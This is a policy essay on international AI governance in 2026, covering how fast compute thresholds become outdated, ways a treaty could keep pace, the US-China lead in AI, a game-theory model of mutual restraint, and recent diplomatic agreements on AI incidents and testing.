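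Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people overstate the problem of speed. It argues that the pace that matters is how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, and that this is slow enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years. That is a good argument about military uses, such as the role of AI in launching nuclear weapons, but it doesn't address dangers that arise inside a developer's computers before any army has adopted the model, as the July hack did.

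### How a fixed threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold becomes looser as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a limit of *L* permits what once took *L* × *gᵗ*. Suppose developers need only a third as much compute each year, the estimate Scher and colleagues use. After two years, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP then permits a model that once took

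10²⁶ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Older estimates mostly agree with that figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of them, which put the gain at roughly three- or fourfold a year. More recent estimates are much higher. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold (*The least understood driver of AI progress*). MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at models that match an ability others have already reached, and estimates a gain of about 60-fold a year.

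| Estimate | Gain per year | What a 10²⁶ limit permits after two years, at the old efficiency | Limit needed to hold ability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Older estimates | 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 times | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²² |
| MIRI, catching up | 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.8 × 10²² |

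Epoch AI's best guess is that a limit starting at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ within two years. A 10²⁴ FLOP training run fits in two racks of recent processors. A treaty could therefore begin with a limit that inspectors can enforce fairly easily and soon need one they can barely enforce.

Thresholds might go out of date more slowly than this under a real cap. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. In an experiment it cites, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who couldn't train larger models would miss some of these gains. They would also have no stronger models to use for distillation, in which a small model trains on a larger one's answers. But companies under a cap would work harder on efficiency, and Epoch AI admits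 that all the estimates rest on thin data.

A fixed cap on training compute would still slow progress. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Suppose the largest training runs also grow threefold a year while efficiency improves tenfold. Effective compute would then grow 30-fold a year without a cap and tenfold with one, since only efficiency would still improve. Measured in powers of ten, the cap would cut annual growth by about a third, from 1.48 to 1. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the cap would cut growth by half on the same measure.

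### Rules that could keep pace

The parties could write the reductions into the treaty at the start, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did. Each cut would then take effect without a new vote, and a government that found the limit too strict would have to win a vote to stop it. A limit that has to fall tenfold in a year must drop by 44 per cent each quarter, since 10^(−1/4) ≈ 0.56. The rate would be hard to choose, because Epoch AI's range of two to 50 times a year implies a quarterly cut of anywhere from 16 to 62 per cent.

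Adjustments that don't need ratification could correct a bad schedule, but the existing procedures for making them are too slow for AI. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations bind every state that doesn't object, but they took more than fifteen months to come into force. By Epoch AI's best guess, a compute threshold would have become about 20 times too loose in that time.

Provisional measures, such as the immediate threshold changes in MIRI's draft treaty, are quicker. States have also applied a whole treaty before it legally bound them. In September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, Syria agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, 41 days after the nerve gas attack that had led to the threat. They could get there so quickly because the convention already had an organisation with trained staff and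 equipment. The fast start did not ensure Syria's lasting compliance.

Rivals can also halt an activity while they negotiate over it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out no nuclear tests for almost three years from late 1958, though no treaty required them to stop. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, days after announcing it would, and the United States followed two weeks later. An AI halt of this kind could begin quickly, but a company that kept its code and chips ready could end it just as quickly.

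Emergency powers are the fastest because legislators have already settled the arguments about them. But an official can't act on a triggering event that nobody has reported. A regulator that could change a limit in a day would still have acted months too late on Anthropic's July models if it had learned about them from METR's review. For AI, prompt reporting from inside companies may save more time than faster voting.

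### How many parties a rule involves

The number of parties that have to agree depends on which stage of AI a rule covers. Only a handful of companies make the best chips, and perhaps a dozen, nearly all American or Chinese, train the most capable models. Rules at these stages would involve about as few parties as the ozone treaty did at first, but more than the missile treaties, which limited only what two governments owned.

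Rules on the use of AI would depend on public cooperation, as pandemic orders did. In 2020 people who stayed at home lowered their own risk of infection as well as everyone else's. A person who gives up a useful AI model loses the benefit at once and gets almost no personal protection. Broad restrictions on users would therefore probably meet more resistance than lockdowns did, and there would be no daily death toll to justify them.

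Private ownership complicates agreement at every stage. A president could order the air force to retire missiles, but needs a law to make Google or OpenAI retire a model. Not all the companies oppose such a law. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September, just as the company was describing how AI had sped up its research. DuPont likewise came to support limits on CFCs. AI's commercial origins can also help negotiators. Perry World House points out that companies' testing practices are already partly public, so governments can refer to them in an agreement more easily than to secret military programmes.

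Open-weight developers have no close counterpart in the older cases, because they can't take back a model once they have published it, whereas DuPont could stop making CFCs and the Soviet Union could cut up its missiles. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months, a precaution that only closed developers take will keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation for about six months.

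### The gap between leaders and followers

*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) cites estimates that American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That fits an Epoch AI comparison from January 2026, which put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is now largely the same as the gap between American and Chinese models, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked highest among open-weight models on an independent index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by only about three months on average. All these figures compare only released models. OpenAI and Anthropic also use stronger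 models internally, so the real gap is probably wider.

China is much further behind in hardware. Mahmood writes that it produces about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States, and that its developers get most of their computing power from American chips that they smuggle in or rent remotely.

### Whether arms control needs equals

Mahmood argues that past arms control worked only between equals, or when a state that could not win the arms race accepted being second. The history of limits on long-range weapons supports this. The Soviet Union rejected international control of atomic energy in 1946 and a missile freeze in 1964, when it was far behind. It accepted SALT I once it had caught up, and New START later set identical limits for both sides.

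Other agreements fit the claim less well. In 1963 the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,200, yet they agreed to ban tests above ground. That agreement did little to slow either side's weapons programme, so it is only a partial exception. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 went further. Britain, which had the world's largest navy, accepted equality with the United States, and Japan accepted 60 per cent of the battleship tonnage allowed to each of them. Neither Britain nor Japan could afford to outbuild the Americans, which partly explains why they accepted these limits.

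Mahmood also makes the stronger claim that no two states of unequal strength have ever agreed to limit a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or held back the weaker side. The 1994 deal between the United States and North Korea is a clear counterexample, since it froze the much weaker state's plutonium production for eight years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, though not a deal between two rivals, bars more than 180 states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them.

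Unequal terms can breed resentment, but they don't always end a treaty. Japan's navy never accepted the ratio in the naval treaty, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the most unequal of these agreements, yet it has lasted since 1970. New START gave both sides the same limits, and its inspections stopped after nine years. Equal terms seem to help most when a treaty would freeze the military balance, because the weaker side then has the most to lose by signing early. A limit on AI training could well freeze that balance, but an exchange of warnings about accidents would not.

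AI is simpler to govern than nuclear weapons in one respect, because only two states lead in frontier AI. China is building up its nuclear arsenal, and Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can work for three nuclear powers of similar strength.

### Whether to widen the lead first

Mahmood reports that American policymakers want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate with China. They expect tighter export controls to persuade Beijing that a deal now would be better than a more lopsided one later. The naval treaty offers some support for this expectation, because Japan accepted its ratio partly to avoid an American building programme it could not match. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gives a different reason for staying ahead, describing the American lead as the best defence against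 Chinese models that attackers are already using.

The main problem with waiting is the time it would take. If Chinese developers moved at half the American pace, the lead would grow by six months a year. To go from nine months to 24 would take

(24 − 9) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 30 months.

Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, American companies would need 15 months to pull ahead, and if Amodei is right, dangerous groups of agents could appear sooner. The companies also couldn't slow down during that time, so the policy would delay the restraint it was meant to bring about.

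Export controls may also become less effective. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they may buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, Washington can wait a while before offering access to chips in exchange for restraint. Otherwise, that offer will be worth less each year, and inspectors will have more Chinese factories to watch.

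A long lead would be more useful for safety than for bargaining. With a two-year lead, American companies could pause for a year and still be ahead, but someone has to be willing to use the time that way. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

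### When restraint holds

A simple model with invented numbers shows why beliefs about danger matter as much as the size of the lead. Two governments each choose whether to restrain AI or race. The middle column gives one government's payoffs if racing carries no risk of losing control. The last column gives its payoffs if any race, even by one side, has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a disaster worth −5 to each.

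| What happens | No risk of disaster | 30 per cent risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 0 | −1.5 |
| Both race | 1 | −0.8 |

With no risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both restrained. With a 30 per cent risk, a government that expects restraint does better to restrain, which gets it 3 rather than 2, but one that expects a race still does better to race. Each side does better to restrain if it thinks the other is more than about 41 per cent likely to do so. Monitoring could provide that confidence, but in this example mutual restraint holds only if the risk is above 20 per cent.

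A wider American lead could make the United States less willing to sign a deal and China more willing. If winning were worth 8 to the United States instead of 5, the risk would have to exceed 38 per cent before restraint became the better choice. China would have less hope of winning and so less reason to race, although a deal that fixed it in second place would also be worth less than 3 to it.

### Where diplomacy stands

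The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials say in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that such talks also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That is a good reason for Washington to attend, though it may make Chinese officials careful about what they disclose.

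China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). During President Xi's state visit later that month, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though the Chinese government's own text still uses "AI" (see the statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). This difference hardly matters in a dialogue, but a treaty would need a shared definition of what it limited.

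In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that their dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Biden and Xi had made a similar promise in 2024 about nuclear weapons only, while Bessent says the new one covers any major military operation. Neither promise includes verification, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or just approved what a machine proposed.

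The AI incident channel has a better precedent in the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. SALT I followed eight months later. The 1971 agreement described the events it covered. For the AI channel, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements didn't explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The United States and China could settle both points without revealing anything about their models.

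Smaller countries and companies have moved separately. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

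On 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

A year is short but feasible for a treaty that imposes few obligations. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents, and it came into force a month later. It probably helped that the convention restricted no one's reactors and that radioactive dust had just drifted across Europe. Negotiators could probably finish a similar agreement on AI incidents within Guterres's year. Independent oversight would be much harder to agree on, since the United States and China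 have not yet agreed to let anyone inspect their developers.

Public campaigns want more than any of this. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed. Far more people marched in New York in 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons. They didn't get a freeze, though the INF Treaty followed five years later for reasons that went well beyond the protests. Campaigners against nuclear tests in the 1950s had a more concrete grievance, because scientists were finding fallout in milk and children's teeth.

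Campaigns like these put far more pressure on the US government than on China's, just as the peace movement of the 1980s troubled Western governments more than the Soviet one. Chinese leaders may have their own reasons for restraint. Mahmood notes that China's spy chief has warned that AI seriously threatens the Communist Party's rule.
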